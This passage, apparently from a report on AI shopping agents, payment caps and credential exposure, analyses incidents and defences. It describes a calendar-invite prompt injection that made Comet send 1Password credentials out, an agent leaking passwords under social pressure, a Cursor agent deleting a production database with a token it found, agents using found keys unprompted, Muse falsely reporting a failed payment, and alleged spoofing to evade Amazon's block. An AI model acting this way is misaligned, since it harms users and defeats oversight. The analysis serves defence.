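Still, few honest customers would add eleven cards in two days, so card testing seems the more likely explanation. In October 2025, hCaptcha, another company that sells bot detection, tested five browser agents, including Comet, on common kinds of abuse. Its *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports that the agents attempted nearly every request, including requests to test lists of card numbers. These results make it plausible that a person directed the Comet agent to test cards, but they are not evidence about this particular account.

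It is also unclear who lost money. If an attacker had taken over the account, its owner lost the points. If the account belonged to the person testing the cards, the points were their own, and the blocks protected the intended victims, the cardholders. HUMAN doesn't give the order's value or say whether the retailer cancelled it.

HUMAN says that the case is not isolated but gives no other examples and no rate. Its article ends by promoting AgenticTrust, a product that lets websites control what agents may do. The counts of cards and payment attempts are specific enough to take seriously as a vendor's record, but nobody outside the company has published a check of them. One case is not enough to support the broader claim that attackers are starting to use agents in this way.

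### Why loyalty points are an uncapped channel

Loyalty points, gift-card balances and store credit are value stored in a shop account, and a logged-in agent can spend them at checkout. If they cover the whole order, no card payment takes place, so neither the card network nor the issuer can check the purchase against a mandate or the limits on an agentic token. The only limits are the balance and the shop's own rules.

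The HUMAN case shows how this can undermine a control on cards. According to the company, its software stopped every card payment, but the agent still completed an order because the account held another way to pay. A spending cap in a separate wallet would have the same weakness. Suppose the grocery customer with the $50 cap also has $90 worth of points in the shop account. If the wallet blocks the $83 order, the agent can pay with points.

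A customer may also take longer to notice missing points than missing money. Fowler learned about his eggs from a card app alert, but a purchase made with points does not trigger one or appear on a card statement. There is also no card charge to dispute, so the customer has to ask the shop to restore the points.

HUMAN recommends that shops let agents browse and compare prices but not add payment methods, change credentials or drain balances. The advice is sensible, though it also describes what HUMAN's product does. To follow it, a shop must first recognise the agent. A shop that cannot recognise agents could ask every customer for a password or code before they redeem points, but this would inconvenience honest customers and would work only if the agent could not read the password or code.

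### Reports from payment companies

The first reports of fake-shop losses from real agent purchases came in November 2026. Payment executives told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that agents' purchases led to more returns than consumers' own purchases. They also described more fraud, including cases where agents bought from fake online shops that never delivered. These reports are the closest public evidence comes to confirming Guardio's scenario outside a test.

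The article gives no figures for how many orders went to fake shops, how much money customers lost or how much higher the return rate was. The executives making these claims are unnamed, and some of their companies have an interest in how risky agents appear. Banks that restrict agents, as JPMorgan Chase does, have a reason to emphasise the risks, while companies that sell payment services for agents have a reason to play them down. Agents also made few card purchases at the time, so a handful of bad orders could have produced a high rate.

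The comparison is also hard to make. Executives at large banks told the Journal that spotting agents was difficult or impossible. A payment company can calculate a return rate for agents only from purchases it knows they made. It would know if the agent paid with an agentic token or if a customer mentioned the agent in a complaint, but usually not if the agent filled in a stored card. The reported problems may therefore come partly from capped channels, and they are weak evidence of how often agents misuse stored cards.

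A spending cap alone would not stop an agent from ordering from a fake shop if the price was within the limit. Restricting the agent to named merchants would help if the payment system verifies the merchant's identity. A single-use virtual card would also help because the shop cannot use it again after the purchase, whereas a stored card may remain usable until the customer cancels it.

Higher product returns are weaker evidence of harm. They may only mean that agents often choose the wrong product, as they did in Visa's tests, and that customers then get their money back. But some merchant executives told the Journal that the temporary card numbers agents use, which protect the customer's real card, had made returns harder to process.

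## Credentials an agent can read: password vaults, files and prompts

A fake shop gets only the details the agent enters there. An agent that can read passwords and keys puts more at risk, because anyone who obtains them can use them later, from another computer, without the agent. An agent can gain access to such credentials in several ways, and users may not notice that they have allowed it.

The most direct way to give an agent a password is to type it into the chat. The model receives it as ordinary text, and it stays in the conversation. Some agents send the whole conversation back to the model before every step, so a password typed once may go to the model's provider dozens of times.

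Agents can also read credentials stored in files. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's configuration file contains every credential the agent uses for email, chat and other services. Many users had left OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that outsiders could read the whole file through a misconfigured page. An agent that can run commands may also search the rest of the computer, including files from unrelated projects. If it keeps notes between tasks, any password in them remains available in later tasks.

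Other secrets appear on web pages. A login code may be in an email, a card number in an order form, and an API key (a password that one program uses to call another) on a settings page. An agent that works from screenshots or page text reads these along with the rest of the page.

A password manager stores the user's logins and cards in an encrypted vault. The agent can't read a locked vault. If the vault is unlocked in the agent's browser, the agent may be able to look up a password as the user would.

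### Filling in a password without showing it

Some systems fill in credentials without showing them to the model. When the agent reaches a login page, separate software checks that the page's address matches the one saved for that login. It may ask the user to approve, then enters the username and password in the form. The model receives only confirmation that the form is complete. 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, says its Secure Agentic Autofill works this way. ChatGPT Wallet does something similar for cards, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card* notes that the retailer doesn't receive the real card number either.

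This design prevents copying because a model that never received a password can't repeat it in a chat, save it in a file or type it into a fake site, even under a successful prompt injection. But the secret also has to stay hidden after the software fills it in. Login forms usually mask a password with dots, but card forms often display the number, so an agent that takes a screenshot of a completed card form may be able to read it.

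The design does not prevent an unwanted purchase, because after login the agent has the same open session as if it had typed the password itself. Operator bought the eggs without ever seeing Fowler's Instacart password or card number. An attacker who can steer the agent with a prompt injection may also not need the card number, if the agent will place the order.

A payment system therefore needs a limit on use as well as a hidden credential. TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* describes a British trial in November 2026 that had both. In the trial, which involved Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer, an agent paid for nine pizzas directly from a customer's account. The agent did not have the banking password, so it could not leak it, and it could request payments through this channel only within limits for each transaction and each month. One pizza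 order in a regulator's test programme is little evidence of how well this arrangement works.

### Comet and the 1Password vault

In March 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, showed how Perplexity's Comet agent could get around the protection that autofill offers for a 1Password vault. The two companies had announced a partnership in September 2025, which 1Password promoted as bringing secure autofill and access controls to Comet, but Comet's users installed the normal browser extension. 1Password reassured customers that the extension worked exactly as it did in Chrome or Firefox, with no special integration that exposed additional data. As a result, the extension treated whoever controlled the browser as the customer, even if it was an agent.

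Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two demonstrations in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and Comet followed them when the user asked it to deal with the meeting. With the settings Zenity observed, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website, so Comet could open the vault without knowing the user's password.

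In the first demonstration, Comet looked up a saved login and sent the username and password to a server the researchers controlled. In the second, it changed the 1Password account's password and sent out the Secret Key, a code 1Password requires to sign in on a new device. With the new password and the key, an attacker could take over the account and read everything in the vault, including logins, private notes, API keys and recovery codes. The user saw only that Comet had finished with the meeting.

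In 1Password's January statement, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) stress that the extension fills in a login only on the matching site and has no function for exporting a whole vault. These limits apply only to the extension. Comet read the password on the vault's own web page, which displays it to anyone who is signed in. An attacker who takes over the account no longer needs the extension.

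It is less clear how well the vault protects payment cards. Hall and Sen say that filling in a card requires a confirmation that a web page cannot hide, and a 1Password help page says that the extension always shows this alert. Yet both texts also explain how to turn on confirmation prompts for cards, which suggests they are optional. Even a mandatory prompt for filling in cards might not be enough. Hall and Sen write that an agent signed in to the web vault may be able to view items there, and they mention no prompt for viewing a card. Zenity's demonstration used a login, so it doesn't show how well cards are protected.

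### What the companies fixed

Perplexity improved its detection of this kind of prompt injection and made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity welcomed both changes but doubts they will keep working, since attackers will find new wordings and users who see many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. It puts more trust in controls that work whatever the model decides. In March 2026, those controls depended on the user's settings.

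| Control | Setting in March 2026 | Effect on Zenity's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sign-in to 1Password's website | On, but users could now turn it off | Turning it off stops the extension from signing Comet in automatically |
| 1Password's approval prompt before filling in a login | Off unless the user chose it | Stops Comet from filling in a login without the user |
| Comet's list of sites closed to the agent | Users had to add each site | Blocks the whole attack if 1Password is on the list |
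| Second factor for signing in to 1Password | The customer's choice | Stops the account takeover, but not the theft of single logins |

Zenity says the attack would have failed if both 1Password controls had been active. But users who installed the extension and kept the default settings remained exposed, except to attacks that Perplexity's better detection and stricter confirmations could catch.

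Perplexity did add one firm block, which The Decoder notes is active by default. It stops the agent from opening files on the user's computer, which Zenity had reported as a separate problem. Zenity says its researchers got past the block twice.

1Password concluded in November 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. It argued that the extension did only what a signed-in customer can do, and that nobody broke its encryption or login checks. This is accurate, but not a good reason to keep the defaults. Someone who leaves a vault unlocked for eight hours normally knows who is using the computer, but may not know what an agent working in a side panel is opening.

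There is no evidence of a real theft by this method. Zenity presents its work as a proof of concept, and neither Zenity nor 1Password mentions a victim or says whether anyone looked for one. A search might well miss a theft, because Comet sent the password out in a request that looks like normal browsing.

Such a theft would also be hard to trace to an agent. If a thief used a stolen shop password a month later, the purchase would look like ordinary account fraud on the customer's statement. The loss would not be a bypass of the agent's spending cap, because the thief would have made the purchase, even though the agent leaked the password.

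### Hannah Fry's agent

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, gave an AI agent real accounts and a bank card to see what it would do. She built the agent, which named itself Cass, on OpenClaw with Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI. The fullest written account is Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). Cass leaked its passwords and, in an unrelated incident, ran up a bill of more than $100.

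The leak happened in a WhatsApp group. The team introduced a software engineer called George, who was actually Fry using another phone number, and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. Cass gave him its API keys, usernames and passwords, and then posted them on a public website. De Boer reports in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* that Cass also disclosed entire chat histories.

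Fry was already familiar with the accounts, but the website was also open to strangers. The published reports don't mention anyone using the passwords or the team losing money through them, and they don't list the card number among the leaked items. The leak shows that a short conversation was enough to get credentials out of this agent, but its owners staged the test for a video and apparently ran it only once.

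Like a stated spending limit, the order not to share secrets with George could be applied only by the model. If software had filled in the passwords for Cass, Cass would have had none to give George. OpenClaw also failed to follow an instruction from Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to Krebs on Security, she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway.

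The bill came from an attempt to buy 50 paperclips. Cass found a good price, but the shops' anti-bot checks stopped it from ordering. It kept trying but never bought any, and the charges for running the model passed $100. The website Claw Times quotes Fry as later saying that Cass "spent hundreds of dollars on paper clips".

According to a summary of the video by tapen in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, the attempt cost so much because Cass sent the entire chat history to the model again for every decision. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. If each step adds *k* tokens to the history, step *n* sends about *nk* tokens, and the total after *N* steps is about *k* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the cost.

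Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history an agent resends, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens. After 100 steps, the agent has sent about 5 million tokens, which cost $25. After 200 steps, it has sent about 20 million, which cost $100. Costs can rise more slowly if the provider charges less for repeated text or the agent shortens its history, but each retry of a blocked checkout still adds to the total.

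A cap on purchases doesn't cover processing costs. Cass could have run up the same bill even if Fry had set a $10 cap on the card, since no shop ever charged for paperclips. The money goes to the model's provider, through an account and key that the agent needs to run. A prepaid balance or a usage limit at the provider would have helped, as would a rule in the agent's software to stop after a certain number of failed attempts. Users whose agent comes with a flat subscription may never see such a bill, but the company that runs the agent still pays for the processing.

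### The key that deleted a company's database

An agent may also use a credential that nobody gave it for the task. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the AI code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Railway hosted the database.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it came across a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found the API token it needed, a key for Railway's systems, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. A single request erased the volume and the backups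 stored in it within nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's system accepted the request as it would any other with a valid token. Only Crane reports that the file was unrelated to the task, but he had little reason to invent a detail that shows his own company stored a powerful token carelessly.

The loss was smaller than it first appeared, because Railway later recovered the database. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, while PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup and its customers were piecing together bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Early coverage such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes the same situation. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours so the customer can undo it. Railway's web dashboard already had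 this delay, but the route the agent took did not.

PocketOS and its customers lost working time and, for a while, their data. A spending cap would not have prevented this, because the agent did not buy anything or move any money.

The case still matters for payments because it shows that an agent can use a credential it finds for anything the credential permits, whatever the agent's task. PocketOS had given the agent project rules, and Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, but Railway could not enforce either. It checked that the token was valid. Shops do much the same with logins, and banks with card numbers. If the file had contained a card number or a key to a service that charges for each use, the agent could have spent money in the same way.

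The Cursor agent ran into an obstacle, looked for another way and found a key that worked. A shopping agent could similarly look for a saved card or a password after its capped wallet declines an $83 grocery order. The Cursor case is one incident from programming, so it makes that behaviour plausible but doesn't show that shopping agents do it.

Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation, and a language model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is accurate. The request to Railway and the location of the token are better evidence.

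### How often agents use credentials they find

An agent can also spend money with a key it finds, without any attack or accident. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, sent his agent a voice message that it had no tool to transcribe. According to a machine-written summary by Summify, the agent found an OpenAI API key in the computer's settings and, without being told to, used it to have OpenAI transcribe the message. OpenAI charges for such use, so if the summary is accurate, the agent made a purchase with a credential it found. The charge was probably a few cents, and Steinberger got the reply he wanted. The same behaviour would be more serious if the key had belonged to his employer or the job had cost $500.

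Incidents like this don't show how often agents misuse credentials, because people report the spectacular failures and the impressive successes, and nobody counts the times an agent could read a key and left it alone. Experiments designed to provoke failures have a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues tested six OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weights model Kimi K2.5. The Decoder reports that the agents leaked secrets and damaged the systems they worked on. The researchers were looking for failures that appear when an agent has tools, memory and several people sending it messages, so their results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use.

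The 2% rate from the ScamWorld test measures only how often an agent hands over credentials to a scam site that asks for them. It doesn't cover how often an agent goes looking for a credential because it is stuck, as in the PocketOS case, or opens a vault because of hidden instructions, as Comet did.

Researchers need to measure these behaviours separately. For the one in the PocketOS case, they could give an agent a task it can't complete with its own access, leave a working key in an unrelated file and count how often the agent uses the key without asking. A payment test could use a capped wallet that declines the order while a saved card remains available in the browser. The results would depend heavily on the instructions. An agent told to finish the job whatever happens would probably use the key more often than one told to stop and ask, and a single percentage for a model would hide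 that difference.

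## Meta's Muse: a capped wallet and a logged-in browser in one agent

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. Muse sends email, shops and books travel, and it takes instructions in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can pay through a wallet that limits each payment, but it also controls a browser in which users can sign in to shops that store their cards. Muse could therefore be a very useful case for studying whether agents pay outside a capped wallet.

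The agent runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud. Its browser is separate from the one on the user's phone or laptop, so it starts without the user's saved cards and open sessions. It gains access to accounts only as the user connects them. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a test of three basic errands. The tester had to share logins through a secure link and connect apps one by one, and the checkout still failed. Muse may be able to pay in two ways, but it did not do so reliably at launch.

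### Paying through Link

Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, stores cards and other payment methods for online checkouts. US users can connect it to Muse. When Muse has an order ready, the user sees the total in the chat and approves it, according to Stripe. Muse pays directly with the user's preferred payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. At any other shop, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase, and Muse enters its number at the checkout. The money comes from the card or account the user saved in Link. Muse never receives the real card's details.

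The approved total acts as a spending cap that the user sets for each purchase. This could catch some mistakes that a plain confirmation prompt would miss. If Muse understated a total, as Operator did with Fowler's eggs, a virtual card for exactly the approved amount would fail at checkout.

How well this works depends on details that Stripe's announcement leaves out. Stripe describes the card as "scoped to the approved purchase" but does not say whether Link allows a margin above the total, for a tip or a change in the delivery charge, or whether the card works at only one shop. Stripe also does not say whether the total in the chat comes from the shop or from Muse, or whether fixed code displays it, as Google's AP2 requires. If Muse's model writes the request, it could describe the wrong item at the right price, and the card would still work.

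Merchants have complained that temporary card numbers make returns harder to process. A shop normally refunds the card that paid, and its staff may ask the customer for the last digits, but a customer whose agent used a virtual card may never have seen the number. Card fees also vary by card type, so a shop could pay more to accept a virtual card than the customer's own card. Stripe promotes Link to businesses by citing higher conversion and authorisation rates, but those benefits apply to shops that accept Link, not to shops that receive a virtual card without having opted in.

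Other agents can use the wallet too. When Stripe introduced it earlier in 2026, its example was an OpenClaw agent that watches for a free restaurant table and pays the deposit. The wallet also helps power payments for Grok Bot and Instinct. If any of these agents also controls a browser logged in to shop accounts, its user has to consider spending through both the wallet and those accounts.

### Paying from a shop account

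Muse can also sign in to a shop as the customer and place an order. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), passwords that users share or type into Muse's browser themselves go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them. eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?*, an explainer from a software vendor, adds that the agent handles only surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real credentials.

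This should make a password leak like Cass's much less likely, but Muse can still spend from a shop account after signing in. If the shop charges a saved card, the payment doesn't go through Link, so Link cannot decline it.

The number of such accounts may grow, because Meta planned at launch to add 1Password support so that Muse could use logins people already have. If a user had ten shop accounts, Muse might then be able to pay through each of them as well as through the user's Link wallet.

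The card's issuer can still ask for a code, but many banks send codes by text message, which Muse may be able to read. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, although he had not given it that specific access. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and that users must turn on two separate settings. Aten said he had not granted those permissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). The dispute was about privacy, and neither man mentioned bank codes in that report.

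### What Sentinel checks

Meta places a separate program called Sentinel between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse and its tools run in a sealed-off part of the virtual machine, and the security services run outside that part. So an attacker who took over the agent could not switch off the security services, according to eesel AI.

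This arrangement is better than Operator's because Sentinel can stop a purchase even if Muse does not ask. Still, Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a language model makes at least some of its decisions. If so, it could fail to recognise that a click places an order.

Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there, and they can limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. Axios doesn't list a spending limit among these options, and Meta doesn't mention one in its launch statement. Meta does promise that Muse will check with the user before making a purchase. On this evidence, Sentinel controls whether Muse may place an order but doesn't cap how much it can spend with a card saved at a shop, although a permission for a single transaction may include the price.

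Even if Sentinel checked prices, it could do so only before the order leaves Meta's machine, and it would miss later changes because the shop and the card issuer handle the charge between themselves. Suppose the user approves an $83 grocery order from a logged-in account, and the shop then replaces two out-of-stock items, raising the bill to $91. The shop charges the saved card $91. If the order used a virtual card limited to $83, the issuer would decline the higher amount, and the shop would have to ask for the difference.

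Free trials expose the same weakness. Muse might sign up for one with the user's approval, and the provider might charge the saved card a month later. Muse takes no action at that point, so Sentinel has nothing to check. A single-use card would protect the user because it would no longer work when the first bill came.

### Amazon's block

Amazon is the most important practical test of the browser route, because so many people keep a card in their Amazon account. Muse could shop there for only twelve days. Amazon began to block it late on Sunday 20 September, Bishop (2026) reported that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reported that users who tried to shop there through Muse saw a warning that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

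Muse had evidently bought things on Amazon by then, because one of Amazon's complaints was about how it behaved during purchases. In the coverage of the dispute, neither company has said which cards were charged, though that is the most important fact for a study of bypasses. An order from a signed-in account would normally be charged to the card saved there, but Muse may also have been able to enter a virtual card from Link.

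Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports Amazon's objections that Meta had not asked permission to use the site, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also objected that Muse could open account pages and order histories when a user told it to. Amazon had tried and failed to persuade Meta to remove the site from Muse.

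Amazon's rules require an agent to include identifying text in its requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Muse left this text out, and Amazon saw it as an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". None of these objections is about agents spending too much. But a shop has to know that an agent is ordering before it can ask for a mandate or apply a limit meant for agents, so the missing text would also have hindered any cap Amazon wanted to enforce.

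Meta's answer to the complaint about credentials comes from its launch statement, published before the block, which claims that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". This seems to contradict Amazon, but both companies could be right if they mean different things by "Muse". Amazon may mean the whole service, which does store customers' credentials, as Meta itself explains. Meta may mean only the language model that reads pages and chooses actions, which may never see a password because other software on the virtual machine stores it and fills it in.

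Meta's plans support this reading. Later in 2026 it intends to offer Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". Meta would have little reason to advertise this if it already couldn't access the data in the standard version. So an Amazon customer who used Muse had to trust Meta as well as the model, which gave Amazon some reason for concern even if Meta's security was good.

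The claim about payment methods is harder to accept in full. Muse has to read a shop's checkout page to place an order, and that page typically shows the saved card's type and last digits, though these are not enough to use the card elsewhere.

The block seems to have worked even though Muse did not identify itself, perhaps because Muse's requests all come from Meta's cloud, whereas Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Amazon had already sued Perplexity over Comet, and some US banks later restricted agents too. Each block closes one channel that has no spending cap, but Muse can still buy from all the other shops where its users are logged in.

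### Two bookings for one hotel stay

A wallet that prompts the user about every payment can still let the total grow too large. In September 2026 a journalist tested Muse by asking it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, and described the result in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary written by AI agents and published without a human reading it first, so they should be read with some caution.

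The journalist provided their card details through a process involving Stripe and the bank Chase. Muse then displayed an error message stating that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a Marriott confirmation number. It had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist a further charge of $408 plus taxes and fees.

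Le Fil IA does not report what the journalist approved, so it is hard to say what went wrong with the payment controls. The journalist may have approved a second attempt after reading that the first had failed. In that case, Link worked as Stripe promises, and the journalist gave both approvals, the second based on false information. Muse may instead have tried again without asking. If it did so through Link, the wallet's approval step failed, which would be much more serious.

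There may not have been a second payment. Hotels often take a card only to guarantee a room and charge it at the end of the stay. The staff cancelled the spare room to prevent a bill, which suggests that the hotel had not yet collected the second $408. An approval step for payments might not catch a booking that is charged later.

Suppose, though, that the user did approve two payments of $408 each. A cap on each purchase does not help, because neither payment exceeds it. If the cap is *c* and the agent makes *n* purchases, it can spend up to *n* × *c*. Under a cumulative cap of *B*, the payment system accepts a new payment only if it and all the earlier ones total no more than *B*. The table applies this to the hotel, leaving out taxes and fees.

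| Limit in the payment system | First booking, $408 | Second booking, $408 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each total | Paid | Paid, if the user believes the first one failed | $816 |
| $450 for each purchase | Paid | Paid | $816 |
| $450 for the whole trip | Paid | Declined | $408 |

AP2 supports both kinds of cap, whereas Stripe mentions only the approval of each total when describing Link in Muse. There may be other limits. According to a Fortune headline displayed beside Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand for Muse was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. The headline does not specify whether these limits applied to each user, to all of Muse's payments together or to something else.

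The hotel test also shows why the agent should not keep the running total. Muse reported that it had spent nothing, so if it had been tracking the budget, it would have started the second booking as if the full $450 were still available. Link or the card issuer could have counted the first $408 regardless of Muse's report.

Such a cap can also inconvenience the user. Someone who wants two rooms has to raise the budget first. If the hotel cancels a booking, the system has to add the money back to the budget, and refunds can take days. For a single errand, a narrower rule might be enough: the user approves one stay at this hotel on these dates, and the wallet blocks a second payment for it. Payment software already does something similar by attaching an identifier to each request, so that sending the same request twice doesn't charge the customer twice. That protects against a repeated request,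 but probably not against an agent that starts over and makes a new booking with a new identifier.

Muse's report was wrong, as Operator's had been, and the journalist found out from a record of the card charge. The journalist lost little or nothing because the hotel agreed to cancel, but the outcome might have been different with a non-refundable room. If both bookings went through Link, the agent overspent inside the capped channel rather than bypassing it, and the cap did not cover that kind of overspending.

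### "Always allow" on Facebook Marketplace

Muse can also cost its user money when it sells things for them. In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales. Muse agreed a price for a keyboard with a buyer called Usman and sent him Robb's home address. When Usman arrived that night with his wife and daughter, Muse answered "yep I'm here!" Usman gave up waiting after 20 minutes. Robb had known nothing about this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

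At first Robb denied having allowed Muse to share his address. When Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and Sood could not tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later went through the records with Meta's team and found that, during set-up, Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered himself. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report.

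So Muse had permission to send the messages, but Robb had expected it to ask him before it accepted an offer. The permission covered sending messages in general, and a message can answer a question about a keyboard, tell a stranger where the seller lives or agree to a sale. Software that checks only whether Muse may send messages will treat all three alike.

Meta offered permanent permission to limit the number of prompts. Its executives told Axios that too many could lead people to approve requests by reflex, a worry Zenity had also raised about Comet. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and carries on with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. That is reasonable, since a seller with thirty enquiries about a keyboard doesn't want thirty prompts, but in this case accepting an offer and giving out an address were wrongly treated as low-risk. Meta promised Robb that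 it would explain the scope of the permission more clearly. Asking separately before Muse accepts an offer would do more, and it would add few prompts because Muse accepts offers far less often than it sends ordinary replies.

Nobody paid for the keyboard. Usman left a negative review but later returned and bought something else from Robb. The harm was that one family wasted a trip and a stranger came to Robb's door. A spending cap would not have helped, as with Heyneman's Davos sponsorship.

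In the other Marketplace case, which came closer to a financial loss, Robb had set a minimum price for an item, and Muse seemingly told a buyer he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged the agent's error when the Associated Press asked about it but did not explain it, according to the Los Angeles Times. There is no report that Robb sold the item at that price.

The minimum was only a stated limit, since no software stopped an offer below it. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If that includes Marketplace messages, Sentinel approved the low offer, presumably because Muse had permission to write to buyers.

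Meta could turn a seller's minimum price into an enforced limit, although free text makes this awkward. A program would have to recognise that "I could do 150 if you come tonight" is an offer of $150 and not a reference to the original price. It would be simpler to let Muse chat freely but make it submit any binding offer as a number in a form. Fixed code could then refuse any offer below the seller's minimum, much as a credential provider under AP2 refuses a payment above the cap.

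## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a shop can shut out a customer's agent

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet agent ten months before it blocked Muse. The dispute is about whether customers can use their own Amazon logins through an agent that Amazon has refused to allow. If the law let Amazon forbid this, any shop could close one of the main uncapped channels for agent payments by sending the agent's developer a letter.

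### From the lawsuit to the refused rehearing

Before Perplexity released Comet in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon shop. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and its agent did not identify itself to Amazon. Software normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website it visits. Amazon still recognised and blocked the agent at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get past the block.

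Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

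On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She had called the decision close, but thought Amazon could probably show that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold eight days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

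A panel of three judges vacated the injunction on 4 August. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw (2026). *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

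### Why the customer is the one who enters Amazon

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the panel's opinion. His argument has five steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company.
2. Accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court used this definition in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.
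3. Comet's agent is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the person who enters.
4. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and the browser there requests Amazon's pages. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
5. The customer is therefore the person who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent's help.

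The inference from where the browser runs to who enters the website's servers is the easiest step to challenge. Someone who steers a drone through a window from another town has arguably entered the house. Smith accepts that a developer might control its agent closely enough to enter the servers itself. He holds only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions are not enough alone, and he doesn't say how much more control would be needed.

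Smith's second argument does not depend on the drone question. American courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they do the same when the statute is applied in civil cases. On Amazon's reading, customers who sent an agent to the shop might have been helping Perplexity commit a crime. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress intended this.

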